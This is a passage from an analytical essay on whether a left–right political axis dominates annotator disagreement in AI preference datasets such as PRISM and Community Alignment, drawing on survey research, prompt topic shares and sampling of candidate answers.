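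Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) quantified both observations in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*. They reanalysed a survey by Broockman, who had asked Americans the same 13 policy questions in early January and late February 2014. Of the 1,137 people who took the first survey, 513 also took the second. The questions covered economic issues such as taxes and Medicare (public health insurance for older people) and social issues such as abortion and gun control. Each question had seven possible answers, with the current policy in the middle and the typical Democratic and Republican positions on either side.

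Lauderdale and colleagues modelled the opinion behind each answer as a sum of three terms:

opinion = position on the axis × loading of the issue + stable personal view of the issue + change between surveys

The first term is ideology, which here means whatever a person's views on other issues can predict. The second is idiosyncrasy, a view the person holds in both surveys that their other views don't predict. The third is instability, which includes careless answers, misread questions and real changes of mind. Asking the same people twice makes it possible to separate idiosyncrasy from instability.

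Averaged over the 13 issues, ideology accounted for 14 per cent of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42 per cent and instability for 45 per cent (rounded). These shares imply that answers to the same question, asked about seven weeks apart, correlate at roughly 0.55, while answers on two different issues typically correlate at no more than about 0.14.

One reply to Converse, which Lauderdale and colleagues trace to Christopher Achen's 1975 work, is that clumsy survey questions make stable attitudes look unstable. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, also argue that researchers have overstated how unstable and incoherent the public is. But even if we treat all of the instability in the three-way split as measurement error and remove it, ideology's share rises from 14 per cent to 25 per cent, and the other three quarters of people's stable opinions would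 still be idiosyncratic.

Among individual issues, the four most ideological were Medicare, taxes, Social Security (the state pension scheme) and health care, which all concern the size of government. Immigration was the most idiosyncratic. People had fairly stable views on it, but their positions on other issues barely predicted those views. The same was true of marijuana. A topic can therefore be among the most heated in politics without loading heavily on the main axis, at least among the American public in 2014. Counting prompts on heated topics may overstate how much a dataset favours a left–right axis.

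How much ideology explains also depends heavily on who answers. When Lauderdale and colleagues split the sample by political knowledge and gave each half its own axis, ideology explained 23 per cent of the variation in the more knowledgeable half and 12 per cent in the other. The axes also differed, since attitudes to guns and unions were the best predictors of other views in the less knowledgeable half but among the worst in the more knowledgeable half. For the questions that Broockman had also put to state legislators, ideology explained 55 per cent of the variation among the legislators and 15 per cent among citizens. Annotators who follow politics closely could therefore have a much stronger left–right axis than the public, even with identical prompts.

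### Why the two surveys differ

The typical correlation between issues is at most about 0.14 in Lauderdale and colleagues' results, compared with up to 0.30 between questions in the Cooperative Election Study. The answer format explains some of this difference. Aldahoul and colleagues used questions with two answers, such as support or oppose, while Broockman's had seven. People are more consistent about the direction of change they want than about how far it should go, so when Lauderdale and colleagues merged the seven answers into three (left of current policy, current policy, right of it), ideology's share rose from 14 to 20 per cent.

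The Cooperative Election Study also had several questions on each issue, and two questions about guns should correlate more strongly than a question about guns and one about health care. This can explain only a little of the gap. If the 46 questions fell evenly into eight issues, and questions on the same issue correlated at 0.6, questions on different issues would still need to correlate at about 0.27 for the first component to account for 32 per cent of the variation.

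The remaining difference may be a real change between 2014 and 2022, when Americans' views on separate issues became more closely tied to party. It may also come from the choice of issues. Lauderdale and colleagues warn that a different set of issues could substantially change their shares. On less prominent issues, they expect the shares of ideology and idiosyncrasy to be smaller and the share of instability to be larger.

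If political judgments correlate at 0.14 instead of 0.30, political prompts must make up 42 per cent of the mix, rather than 25 per cent, for politics to come first in the two-block example. Both correlations come from opinions about policies, and people's judgments of how a chatbot discusses those policies could be more or less closely correlated.

### One weak axis or several?

If the main axis explains so little, researchers may have missed other axes. Adding a second axis to Lauderdale and colleagues' model raised the share explained by ideology from 14 to 24 per cent. They take this as evidence that a single axis captures only a modest part of public opinion, even in a two-party country.

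In *The Structure of Political Choices*, Marble and Tyler (2021) argue that such debates confuse dimensionality, the number of axes people share, with constraint, how well those axes predict a person's opinions. The two can vary independently. A single axis could predict almost everything, as in the US Senate, or very little. In the second case, the rest of each person's opinions would be idiosyncratic, so adding more shared axes wouldn't help predict them. Their example is a fiscal conservative who supports generous unemployment benefits, perhaps after having been unemployed.

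To measure dimensionality and constraint, they first reduced every question to two possible answers. They then used 10 per cent of the answers as test data and counted how many the model predicted correctly, repeating this ten times so that every answer served as test data once. The estimate of dimensionality is the number of axes that gave the best predictions. The estimate of constraint is the improvement over a model with no axes, which predicts the more common answer to each question.

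| People and questions | Correct with one axis | Gain over no axis |
|---|---|---|
| US senators, 645 votes, 2005–07 | nearly 90% | about 20 points |
| State legislators, 31 policy questions | about 83% | over 20 points |
| Self-described liberals and conservatives, 28 questions | 73% | 13 points |
| US public, 10 questions about bills in Congress, 2012 | 71% | 8 points |
| US public, 28 questions, 2012 | 69% | 7 points |

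Adding a second axis didn't improve predictions of the public's answers in either survey, and it made them worse in the survey about bills. Marble and Tyler conclude that American public opinion has one dimension and low constraint, meaning that people's positions on that dimension only weakly predict their answers. A single axis correctly predicts about 20 per cent of the answers that a model without axes gets wrong, compared with 67 per cent for senators and state legislators.

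Lauderdale and colleagues did find a second axis, but the two teams measured different things. Lauderdale and colleagues calculated a share of variation in the same answers they used to fit the model, and an extra axis can raise that share by fitting accidental patterns. Counting correct predictions on test data avoids this problem but can miss improvements in the model's estimates. If a second axis changes the estimated chance that someone supports a policy from 60 to 80 per cent, the prediction is "support" both times and the count stays the same. Marble and Tyler report that other criteria for choosing the number of axes led to the same conclusions. A real second axis could also be hard to detect if few questions depend on it, as may be the case with only 10 questions about bills.

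The teams agree on the main point that, in these surveys, a left–right axis can explain more disagreement than any other shared axis and still leave most of it unexplained. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026) reports a similar result from British surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly: many citizens hold meaningful opinions in combinations that no ideology would predict, and these opinions affect how they vote. A model of annotators with only a few shared axes would miss such views. To learn them, it would need several judgments by the same annotator on the same issue.

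Marble and Tyler contrast politics with films. When other researchers fitted comparable models to Netflix ratings, predictions didn't start to get worse until the models had 30 to 60 dimensions. Marble and Tyler suggest that parties bundle policies into two competing packages, while nothing does the same for entertainment. The Netflix data were also far larger than any of these surveys, which makes weak axes easier to find. Still, the comparison suggests that judgments outside politics may spread over many small axes. If so, a left–right axis could be the largest one in a mixed set of prompts partly because taste is so fragmented, while explaining little of the overall disagreement.

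### Broad questions and specific ones

Both the topics and the wording of survey questions affect the left–right axis. Rovny and Marks (2016) argue in *Issues and Dimensions* that the structure researchers detect in public opinion depends on how general the questions are.

In a survey by Sabin-Miller and colleagues, Americans placed themselves on a liberal–conservative scale for each of 13 issues, and separately agreed or disagreed with specific policy statements. On global trade and corporate regulation, people's placements closely followed their general ideology. But liberals and conservatives gave broadly similar answers to the specific statements on these two topics, and both tended to agree with the liberal position.

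Trade would have a large loading on the left–right axis with the first set of questions and a small one with the second. Annotators who judge AI responses react to specific text, which seems closer to answering the second set. But a response can also contain party names or familiar slogans that trigger the kind of reaction people have to the first set, so two prompts on the same topic could have quite different loadings.

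### Beyond the United States

Most of this evidence is American, and in the United States people with conservative views on social issues tend to hold conservative views on economic ones too. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (2019), Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto used surveys from 99 countries to test how common this is. They found that the American pattern is uncommon and that the two more often correlate negatively, so people who want to protect traditional culture also tend to want the government to protect them economically. They describe this as a contrast between protection and freedom.

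Combining countries with opposite patterns can remove the left–right axis from the data. Suppose economic and cultural conservatism correlate at +0.3 in one country and −0.3 in another, and the two countries are otherwise alike. In the combined sample the correlation is zero, so the data contain two separate axes of equal strength instead of a single left–right axis, even though each country has a clear political structure of its own.

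The best-known axes from international surveys draw on a wider range of questions than the American studies used. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart developed them from the World Values Survey, first with Wayne Baker and later with Christian Welzel, and researchers now call them the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and uses questions about the importance of God, obedience in children, national pride, respect for authority and abortion. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and uses questions about trust in other people, happiness, signing petitions, acceptance of homosexuality, and whether economic and physical security should come before self-expression and quality of life.

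Neither dimension is the left–right axis. Abortion and homosexuality divide political camps in many countries, but here they share their axes with questions about happiness, trust and raising children. None of the ten questions is about redistribution or taxes, which divide the economic left from the right. This fits the idea that a broader set of questions produces different leading axes, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Inglehart and Baker chose the ten questions themselves, five for each dimension.

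The dimensions also describe countries much better than they describe people. Together they account for more than 70 per cent of the variation between national averages on the ten questions, but individuals' answers to the same questions are much more weakly correlated. A dataset with annotators from many countries would contain disagreement both between countries and within them. The leading axis learned from it could then separate annotators by country, even if the main division within each country were between left and right.

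## Do dialogue datasets contain too many politically contested prompts?

Pollsters write the questions in an opinion survey, so they decide how political it is. In dialogue datasets such as PRISM, the annotators write the prompts, but the researchers' instructions still influence what they write about. To judge whether a dataset has too many politically contested prompts, we need to know what share it has and what share it should have. We can roughly estimate the share it has by sorting the prompts by topic, but people disagree about what the share should be.

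### What PRISM asked people to discuss

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers and recorded their 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening prompt, rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they rated highest. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations, two of each type in the table below, and chose the type before writing the prompt.

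| Conversation type | What to talk about | Share of conversations | Topics that became more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | anything | 39% | popular culture, recipes, travel |
| Values-guided | "something important to you or that represents your values" | 31% | relationships, job searches, religion |
| Controversy-guided | "something controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country" | 30% | gender and LGBTQ+ identity, Israel–Palestine, abortion |

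The unguided conversations were meant as a neutral baseline, and the other two instructions were meant to draw out more subjective prompts. The values instruction suggested work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture as subjects.

Kirk and colleagues used a language model to represent the meaning of each opening prompt as a list of numbers, then grouped prompts with similar numbers into 22 topic clusters. These clusters cover about 70 per cent of the prompts, and the rest were too scattered to belong to any cluster. The researchers then used a regression to test how the instructions affected the frequency of each topic, accounting for age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. Climate change was the only topic whose frequency did not differ significantly between conversation types.

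The values instruction mentioned politics, but the topics it raised were mostly personal. The controversy-guided instruction asked for disagreement within a community, culture or country, which need not be between left and right. PRISM's prompts include a request for the arguments about Bolivia's access to the sea, a suggestion that people should eat more dog meat, and questions about Australia's 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice. Some of these issues divide political parties in one country but matter little in another.

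### What share of the prompts is contested?

Ten of the clusters cover issues that often divide political camps: elections and parties (401 prompts), Israel and Palestine (320), gender and LGBTQ+ identity (286), climate change (193), abortion (158), economic policy and inequality (135), immigration (131), the death penalty and assisted dying (119), race (99), and wars such as the one in Ukraine (84). Together they contain 1,926 prompts, or 24 per cent of the total, which is a rough estimate of the share that is politically contested.

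This count includes some prompts that are hardly contested, such as a question about which political parties France has. It also misses some contested prompts, because an issue needed at least 80 prompts to form a cluster. For example, none of the 22 clusters is about gun laws, although a finer search found a group of very similar prompts about them, mostly from White Americans. If the unclustered prompts are contested as often as the clustered ones, the share rises to about 34 per cent. I left out religion because many of its prompts ask only whether God exists. Including it would add 5.5 percentage points to the original figure.

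In the two-block example, politics became the first axis once political prompts reached 25 or 42 per cent of the total, depending on how strongly political judgments correlated. PRISM's share of 24 to 34 per cent is close to the lower threshold and well below the higher one. The mix of prompts could therefore be enough to put a political axis first in PRISM, but it doesn't guarantee this.

### Who asks about what

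PRISM's participants judged answers only to their own prompts, and few of these prompts were alike. Kirk and colleagues found 273 groups of very similar prompts by different people, with an average of just under four prompts each, or about 13 per cent of all prompts. When they grouped only prompts that differed in little more than punctuation and capital letters, the three largest groups were greetings such as "Hello". The next two groups, with 14 prompts each, were questions about whether God exists and what the model thinks about abortion.

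Because people share so few prompts, differences between people are hard to distinguish from differences between topics. Suppose everyone dislikes refusals and likes recipes with exact quantities. Suppose also that answers about abortion differ mainly in whether the language model refuses, and answers about cooking mainly in how exact they are. A statistical model could then place someone who asked only about abortion at one end of an axis, for caring about refusals, and someone who asked only about cooking at the other, for caring about precision. Yet the two would agree about every answer if they saw the same ones. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this problem with a similar example, in which men ask more about aliens and one language model happens to know little about them.

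PRISM's design limits this problem, because most participants held conversations of all three types. But participants chose which controversy to raise, and the choice depended partly on where they came from. Participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from nearly every other region. Participants from the Middle East, 94 per cent of whom were from Israel, were much more likely to ask about Israel and Palestine. An axis that seems to separate views on these issues could therefore partly reflect which countries participants came from.

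In PRISM, conversation type and demographics together explained only 3 per cent of the variation in whether a person chose a given topic, averaged over the 22 topics. This is mildly reassuring, but the demographic questions did not cover party or ideology, so we don't know how closely topic choice follows a person's politics. Without a direct measure of ideology, a left–right axis is also hard to confirm in this dataset. Researchers would have to use religion or participants' written descriptions of their values instead.

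Some disagreement remains even when the topic is the same. When the prompts and answers were nearly identical, different people's scores still spanned 36 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 100. Part of that range must come from some people scoring more leniently than others, but it would be surprising if all of it did.

Although contested prompts make up a large share of PRISM, the participants who held conversations wrote an average of only 1.4 each in the ten contested clusters. In the two-block example, even two political judgments predict only 14 per cent of the variance in a third. Rating up to four answers to the same prompt would help somewhat, but an annotator's political position would remain very uncertain. PRISM could therefore overrepresent contested prompts relative to ordinary disagreement and still have too few from each person to measure their politics well.

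### Community Alignment and HUMAINE

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team had earlier run a separate survey of about 15,000 people. The annotators first judged answers to prompts the team had prepared, then wrote prompts of their own.

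Community Alignment's prepared prompts contain almost no politics by design. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 1,146 of them in English and professional translators put them into the other languages. The model's instructions excluded politics, misinformation, hate speech, human and civil rights, and physical and mental health. The prompts cover writing and editing, general knowledge, recommendations, life advice, planning, and curiosity about AI. The team chose these uses partly because its earlier survey had found that people's preferences varied most there, so the prompts are not a random sample of everyday requests. Like PRISM's prompts, they are weighted towards disagreement, but outside politics.

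Zhang and colleagues reused PRISM's values instruction, which mentions politics, when they asked annotators to write their own prompts. If annotators responded to it as PRISM's participants did, they wrote mainly about relationships, work and religion. Annotators also wrote every follow-up message, so politics could come up later even in conversations with a prepared opening.

Community Alignment avoids much of PRISM's difficulty in separating differences between annotators from differences between topics, because at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator also held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. The opening prompts were prepared under an instruction to avoid politics, so their first-turn judgments can serve as a holdout set of non-political topics, although some prompts may still be political.

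HUMAINE is closer to PRISM's unguided conversations. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and let them talk to two models at once about anything they liked. A language model labelled each conversation by subject. The most common subjects were health (12.9 per cent), sport (8.8), technology (8.1), cooking (7.6) and creative arts (7.5). The labeller's list of 20 subjects did not include politics, so some political conversations may have been labelled as law or history. Unlike PRISM, HUMAINE recorded participants' party affiliation, so researchers could compare a learned axis with it.

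In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned two years later and followed the same three instructions, plus a new one about emotional wellbeing. One team's choice of instructions can therefore influence the mix of prompts in several datasets.

### How often people talk politics with chatbots

Public conversation logs give some idea of how much ordinary use is political. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. A conversation counted as political if at least one of the user's messages concerned government or public power. This broad definition includes asking how a welfare benefit works or drafting a complaint to a public agency.

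| Source of conversations | Political share | Users state a position, as a share of political conversations |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat: public ChatGPT services whose users agreed to release their data | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat: a site for trying out and comparing models | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat: conversations that users made public through a link | 18.7% | 27.8% |

Aldahoul and colleagues found a similar figure using a different classifier and a definition that excluded passing mentions of politics. They counted 1,493 political conversations among 42,300 WildChat conversations from users in the United States, or 3.5 per cent. The much higher share in ShareChat probably reflects what people think is worth sharing, so 3 to 4 per cent is a better estimate of ordinary use.

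None of these collections is a representative sample of chatbot users. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of how people use their own products, which should be closer to typical use, but as Zu notes, they don't estimate political use. The political share in WildChat ranges from 2.3 per cent in North America to 5.8 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, and from 2.6 per cent of conversations with one user message to 12.4 per cent of those with 11 or more. The classifier probably counts too much as political, since people who labelled a sample by hand rejected 23 per cent of the messages it had marked as political.

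Even so, PRISM's share of contested prompts is roughly seven to ten times the political share of ordinary use. The gap is probably wider for contested prompts alone, because most political messages in the logs are not very contentious. Across the three collections, 65 per cent of political messages sought information, 13 per cent asked for help with writing, 12 per cent asked for help with a document, and only 9 per cent expressed an opinion or argued. Elections and voting made up 4.8 per cent of WildChat's political conversations, or about 0.16 per cent of all its conversations. PRISM's cluster for elections and parties contains 5 per cent of all its prompts, about 30 times that share.

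With 3.5 per cent political prompts, the two-block example has 7 political prompts and 193 everyday ones. Even if all seven political judgments were identical, their axis would have an eigenvalue of only 7, against about 20 for taste, so an axis that affects only political prompts could not come first. This assumes that a single taste runs through all the everyday prompts. If everyday taste instead split into about ten unrelated kinds, each affecting a tenth of the everyday prompts, and the political judgments correlated at 0.30, the eigenvalues of the political axis and the largest taste axis would be about equal.

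### Too many compared with what?

These figures are evidence of an oversupply only if a dataset should contain the same share of politics as ordinary use. That baseline makes sense for a developer who wants to know how users differ over typical requests. But even if only a small share of conversations are political, many people can still have one. If each conversation has a 3.5 per cent chance of being political, someone who has 50 conversations has an 83 per cent chance of at least one political conversation. The true figure is probably lower, because some people are far more interested in politics than others, but political answers may well reach a large share of regular users.

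The frequency and tone of political conversations can also change with the news. Zu compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump. Users in the United States did not have substantially more political conversations after the call, but they expressed more opinions, more extreme positions and more hostility. Conversations elsewhere did not change comparably. The mix of topics in PRISM also depends on when its prompts were collected. Its data come from November and December 2023, soon after the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October, which may be why Israel and Palestine formed its second-largest contested cluster.

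Another possible baseline is what is at stake. A slanted answer about an election could do more harm than a dull poem. According to Zu, OpenAI reported about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, so if only one in a hundred were political, that would be 180 million. The potential harm and the volume are good reasons to study political answers closely, but weaker reasons to give them a large share of a general dataset. There is no agreed way to weigh a biased answer about immigration against bad medical advice, and health was the most common subject in HUMAINE. High stakes also don't imply left–right disagreement. Someone appealing against the loss of a benefit has a lot to lose, but liberals and conservatives probably want much the same help with the appeal letter.

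Kirk and colleagues instead chose their prompts to cover the subjects on which they expected people to disagree most. They contrast asking for the capital of France with asking whether abortion is wrong. We would learn little about people's values from their ratings of answers to the first question, however many we collected. They argue that earlier collections of chatbot conversations came from narrow communities and consisted largely of coding and other practical tasks.

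If PRISM had matched WildChat's proportions, about 264 of its 8,011 conversations would have been political, and the user would have stated a position in only about 22, far too few to study disagreement over abortion or immigration. The HUMAINE results are another reason to choose sensitive prompts deliberately. When participants compared two models on trust, ethics and safety, they declared a tie 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when they chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open-ended conversations seldom bring out these qualities, and recommend separate tests built around sensitive topics and ethical boundaries. They acknowledge that the models may be similar on safety, in which case choosing different prompts would help less.

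The main objection to seeking out controversy is that it favours disagreements people already know about. When asked for something controversial, most people will think of a public dispute, such as one over abortion or a war. They are less likely to think of how a chatbot should comfort a grieving person, although people may disagree about that just as much. If researchers then find that the leading axis is political, the result may only reflect what they asked for. The values instruction partly reduces this problem, since it brought in more prompts about relationships, work and religion. Community Alignment's prepared prompts reduce it further, but the team again decided in advance where to look for disagreement.

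Prompts that people write on request may also differ from the political requests they normally make. Kirk and colleagues note that questions such as "what do you think of abortion?" were more common than statements of belief. A model can respond to such a question by giving an opinion or declining to. Annotators may disagree strongly over those responses but very little over how well a model helps someone with a political document. Kirk and colleagues also point out that asking for controversy can encourage hateful or otherwise harmful content.

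Researchers can collect many contested prompts without letting them dominate the analysis. Pollsters often interview extra members of a small group so that they can study it properly, then give each of those interviews less weight in the national total. In PRISM, giving each contested prompt about a ninth of the weight of any other would reduce their effective share from 24 per cent to about 3.3 per cent, the share in WildChat. Analysts could then report the leading axis with and without this weighting to show how much it depends on the choice of baseline. They could also fit the model to the unguided conversations alone, but would then have only about two per person. Neither method would fully separate the effect of the person from that of the topic, because each participant would still have judged answers only to their own prompts.

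## How do the answers on offer and the choice of annotators shape the axis?

A prompt's topic only partly decides whether a judgment of the answers is political. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, divide the making of a preference dataset into three steps. Researchers collect a prompt, generate two responses to it and ask an annotator to choose between them:

probability of a recorded choice = P(prompt) × P(responses, given the prompt) × P(choice, given the prompt and responses)

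The axis depends on the mix of prompts, how researchers generate the responses, and which annotators they recruit. Researchers can measure a preference only if the responses differ on it.

### One prompt, two pairs of answers

Suppose a prompt asks whether the country should admit more immigrants. In the first pair of answers, one argues for admitting more and the other for admitting fewer. In the second pair, one lists the main arguments on both sides and the other declines to discuss politics. Four invented annotators differ in their political views and in whether they want chatbots to discuss politics. If the two answers in each pair have loadings of +1 and −1 on the trait that pair concerns, and both have 0 on the other trait, the Bradley–Terry model gives these results.

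| Annotator | Politics | Should chatbots discuss politics? | Picks "more" over "fewer" | Picks the arguments over declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | yes | 88% | 88% |
| B | left | no | 88% | 12% |
| C | right | yes | 12% | 88% |
| D | right | no | 12% | 12% |

The first pair of responses separates annotators on the left from those on the right, while the second separates those who want an answer from those who don't. Counting prompts by topic would classify both pairs as political. But if every political prompt in a dataset came with the second kind of pair, no left–right axis would appear, even if the annotators disagreed strongly about immigration. PRISM's responses are often closer to the second pair, according to Movva and colleagues, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content and values.

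The share of contested prompts in PRISM, 24 to 34 per cent, is therefore an upper estimate of the share that can contribute to a left–right axis. If only half of those prompts drew politically different answers, the share would be 12 to 17 per cent, below the minimum of 25 per cent needed for politics to be the first axis in the two-block example.

The second pair could still reflect some political differences indirectly. If conservatives disliked refusals more than liberals did, perhaps because they expected chatbots to refuse them more often, the axis would correlate with ideology even though neither answer expressed a political position.

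### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues tested whether chatbots' answers vary as much as people's preferences do. Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, they used the polling company YouGov to survey nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They showed each participant 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast.

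Every prompt came with four short answers. Three were curated, with one for each end of a value dimension and a balanced one in between. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In 70 per cent of the sets, the curated answers varied on one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions (traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values). In the rest, they varied on individualism or gender roles.

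Zhang and colleagues scored secular-rational and self-expression answers as 1, balanced answers as 0.5, and traditional and survival answers as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but many fell into each of the four possible combinations of values.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in their own words. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or more self-expressive than the balanced one. On the curated answers, its judgments were right 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. Zhang and colleagues report this as the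 models matching 41 per cent of human preferences.

The models' lean is well supported, because each score averages answers to many prompts and the researchers repeated the test 20 times per model. The spread of human preferences is harder to interpret, because each participant made few scored choices. A participant saw about 14 sets on the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension, and the main analysis left out every choice of the default answer. Americans picked the default 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent, so the average American had about three scored choices per dimension.

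With so few choices, chance alone produces a wide spread of scores. If people picked at random among the three curated answers, three times per dimension, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, and about 40 per cent of them would be at or above the midpoint on both dimensions. So if the lowest model scores were near the midpoint, a figure like 41 per cent could arise even if nobody had consistent values. People probably do have consistent values, but the spread of scores can't show that. A latent axis exists only if people who choose the traditional answer to one prompt tend to choose it for other prompts too.

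*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured similarity between models directly. Given 100 open-ended requests, different models often wrote very similar responses, sometimes with long passages in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same prompt will look similar anyway, because they share a subject and a format. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent had similarity scores above 0.8, which the earlier paper had used as a sign of convergence.

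This criticism doesn't account for all of the effect, since the earlier paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found plenty of repetition. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 other models, and 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. They point out that *Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers for comparison. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) recounts a study that did, in which Wenger and Kenett (2026) found that models' responses to standard creativity tasks resembled each other substantially more than people's did.

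General similarity between texts, however, is a poor measure of how much they differ politically. Two answers about immigration could share nearly all their wording but recommend opposite policies, or share a slant but be worded very differently. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used is more relevant because it compared the values in the answers, although it did not compare their left–right positions.

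### Asking for answers that differ

Researchers usually generate candidate answers independently, by running one or several models repeatedly on the same prompt. If an answer has probability p of being traditional, the chance that a set of four contains at least one traditional answer is:

1 − (1 − p)⁴

Zhang and colleagues found at least one traditional answer in 15 per cent of sets, averaged across models. If the chance of an answer being traditional were the same for every prompt, it would be about 4 per cent, and a set would need about 23 answers to have a 60 per cent chance of including a traditional one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed the wording of answers more than their values and did not reliably help.

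Zhang and colleagues instead use negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values", without saying which values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one survival answer from 30 to 53 per cent.

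They also used PRISM's opening prompts to test whether this affects what models can learn from a dataset. A language model judge replaced the human annotators and always chose the answer closest to one assigned value, such as tradition. They then trained Llama models on its choices and had the judge compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the training had not moved the model towards the value. The table gives the results for the larger of two Llama models, trained first to imitate the chosen answers and then to prefer them to the rejected ones.

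| Assigned value | One model, independent answers | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The judge chose among PRISM's original answers only by the assigned value, yet training on its choices barely made the model more traditional. When the answers did not differ on the value, the judge declared a tie and the researchers picked a winner arbitrarily, so those choices contained no information about the value. Using 21 models instead of one made little difference.

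This is good evidence that PRISM's answers make some preferences hard to learn, but it doesn't show that they hide a left–right axis. The win rates for self-expression and survival were clearly above 50 per cent, so the answers carried some information about those preferences. Changing a model's behaviour may also take a stronger signal than detecting that annotators differ does.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that PRISM's models had already been through alignment training, so participants could not show how they would have judged a wider range of behaviour. The range narrows further after the opening prompt, because both answers come from the model the participant rated highest. Those answers are more alike in style and content, and their scores are closer together. A political axis should therefore be easiest to find in PRISM's opening turns.

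### Can curated answers build in an axis?

Deliberately varied answers can reveal disagreements that default answers hide, but researchers must decide how the answers vary. For each prompt in their survey, Zhang and colleagues generated answers on four value dimensions. When choosing which set to keep, they favoured answers that were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible. Such answers are more likely to split annotators evenly, and even splits have the most variance, so the selection gave the chosen dimensions a better chance of producing a large axis.

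Those dimensions also overlap with politics. The definition of self-expression values that the researchers gave their judge includes environmental protection, gender equality, LGBTQ+ equality and a welcoming attitude to foreigners. An axis learned from answers that vary on these values could match party or ideology even if none of the prompts were political. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. One answer might offer comfort through faith, and another might say healing takes time. In a country where religious people mostly vote for the right, this everyday prompt could contribute to a political axis.

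Community Alignment's answers are less tightly controlled. In the opening turn, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and a default one, and in later turns all four were negatively correlated. The instruction named no particular values, so the contrasts depended on what Llama generated for "diverse values." If its output tends to follow familiar political divisions, those divisions could appear in answers to requests for recipes or travel tips.

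However, curated answers can't make people disagree consistently. If annotators chose between religious and secular replies only by which was better written, their choices of religious or secular replies would not correlate across prompts, and no religious axis would appear. The choice of answers determines which disagreements can show up and gives some an advantage, but whether one becomes the leading axis still depends on the annotators.

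Zhang and colleagues had some evidence for choosing the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. In an exploratory study, about 200 people in each of the five countries judged ten sets of answers and then wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. When the researchers sorted the written answers by the values they reflected, the two dimensions stood out. But the participants had just judged answers that varied on the researchers' four dimensions, which may have made them more likely to express those values in their own.

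The researchers write that the two dimensions "do not fully capture the extent of human preference heterogeneity". Their main purpose was to show that existing datasets miss even these broad differences, and the dimensions don't have to be the most important ones for that. They consider the evidence for negatively correlated sampling weaker, because ideally it would also help with many other kinds of preference. They also note that participants may have chosen answers for reasons unrelated to the intended values, and might have used different criteria for their own prompts.

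A weak left–right axis in PRISM therefore would not show that its participants agree about politics, because they may have had little to disagree about in the answers. A strong axis in Community Alignment would also not show that chatbots' usual answers divide people politically. To separate the effect of the answers from that of the prompts, the same people would have to judge both independent and deliberately varied answers to the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues generated both kinds for PRISM's prompts, but used only a language model to choose between them.

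### Annotators who lean one way

Even with well-chosen prompts and answers, a left–right axis needs annotators from both sides. If everyone in a pool had the same political position, that position could not explain any of their disagreements. Statisticians use the term "restriction of range" for this loss of correlation in a narrow sample.

The two-block example shows how much a lopsided pool matters. Suppose annotators belong to two camps, left and right. In an evenly split pool, political position explains 30 per cent of the variance in each political judgment, so those judgments correlate at 0.30. If a share q of the pool is on the left, the variance in political position is 4q(1 − q) times its value in an even pool. The other sources of variance and the 0.10 correlation among everyday judgments stay the same.

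| Left and right in the pool | Variance in political position | Correlation among political judgments | Political prompts needed for politics to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 67% and 33% | 0.89 | 0.28 | 27% |
| 75% and 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 29% |
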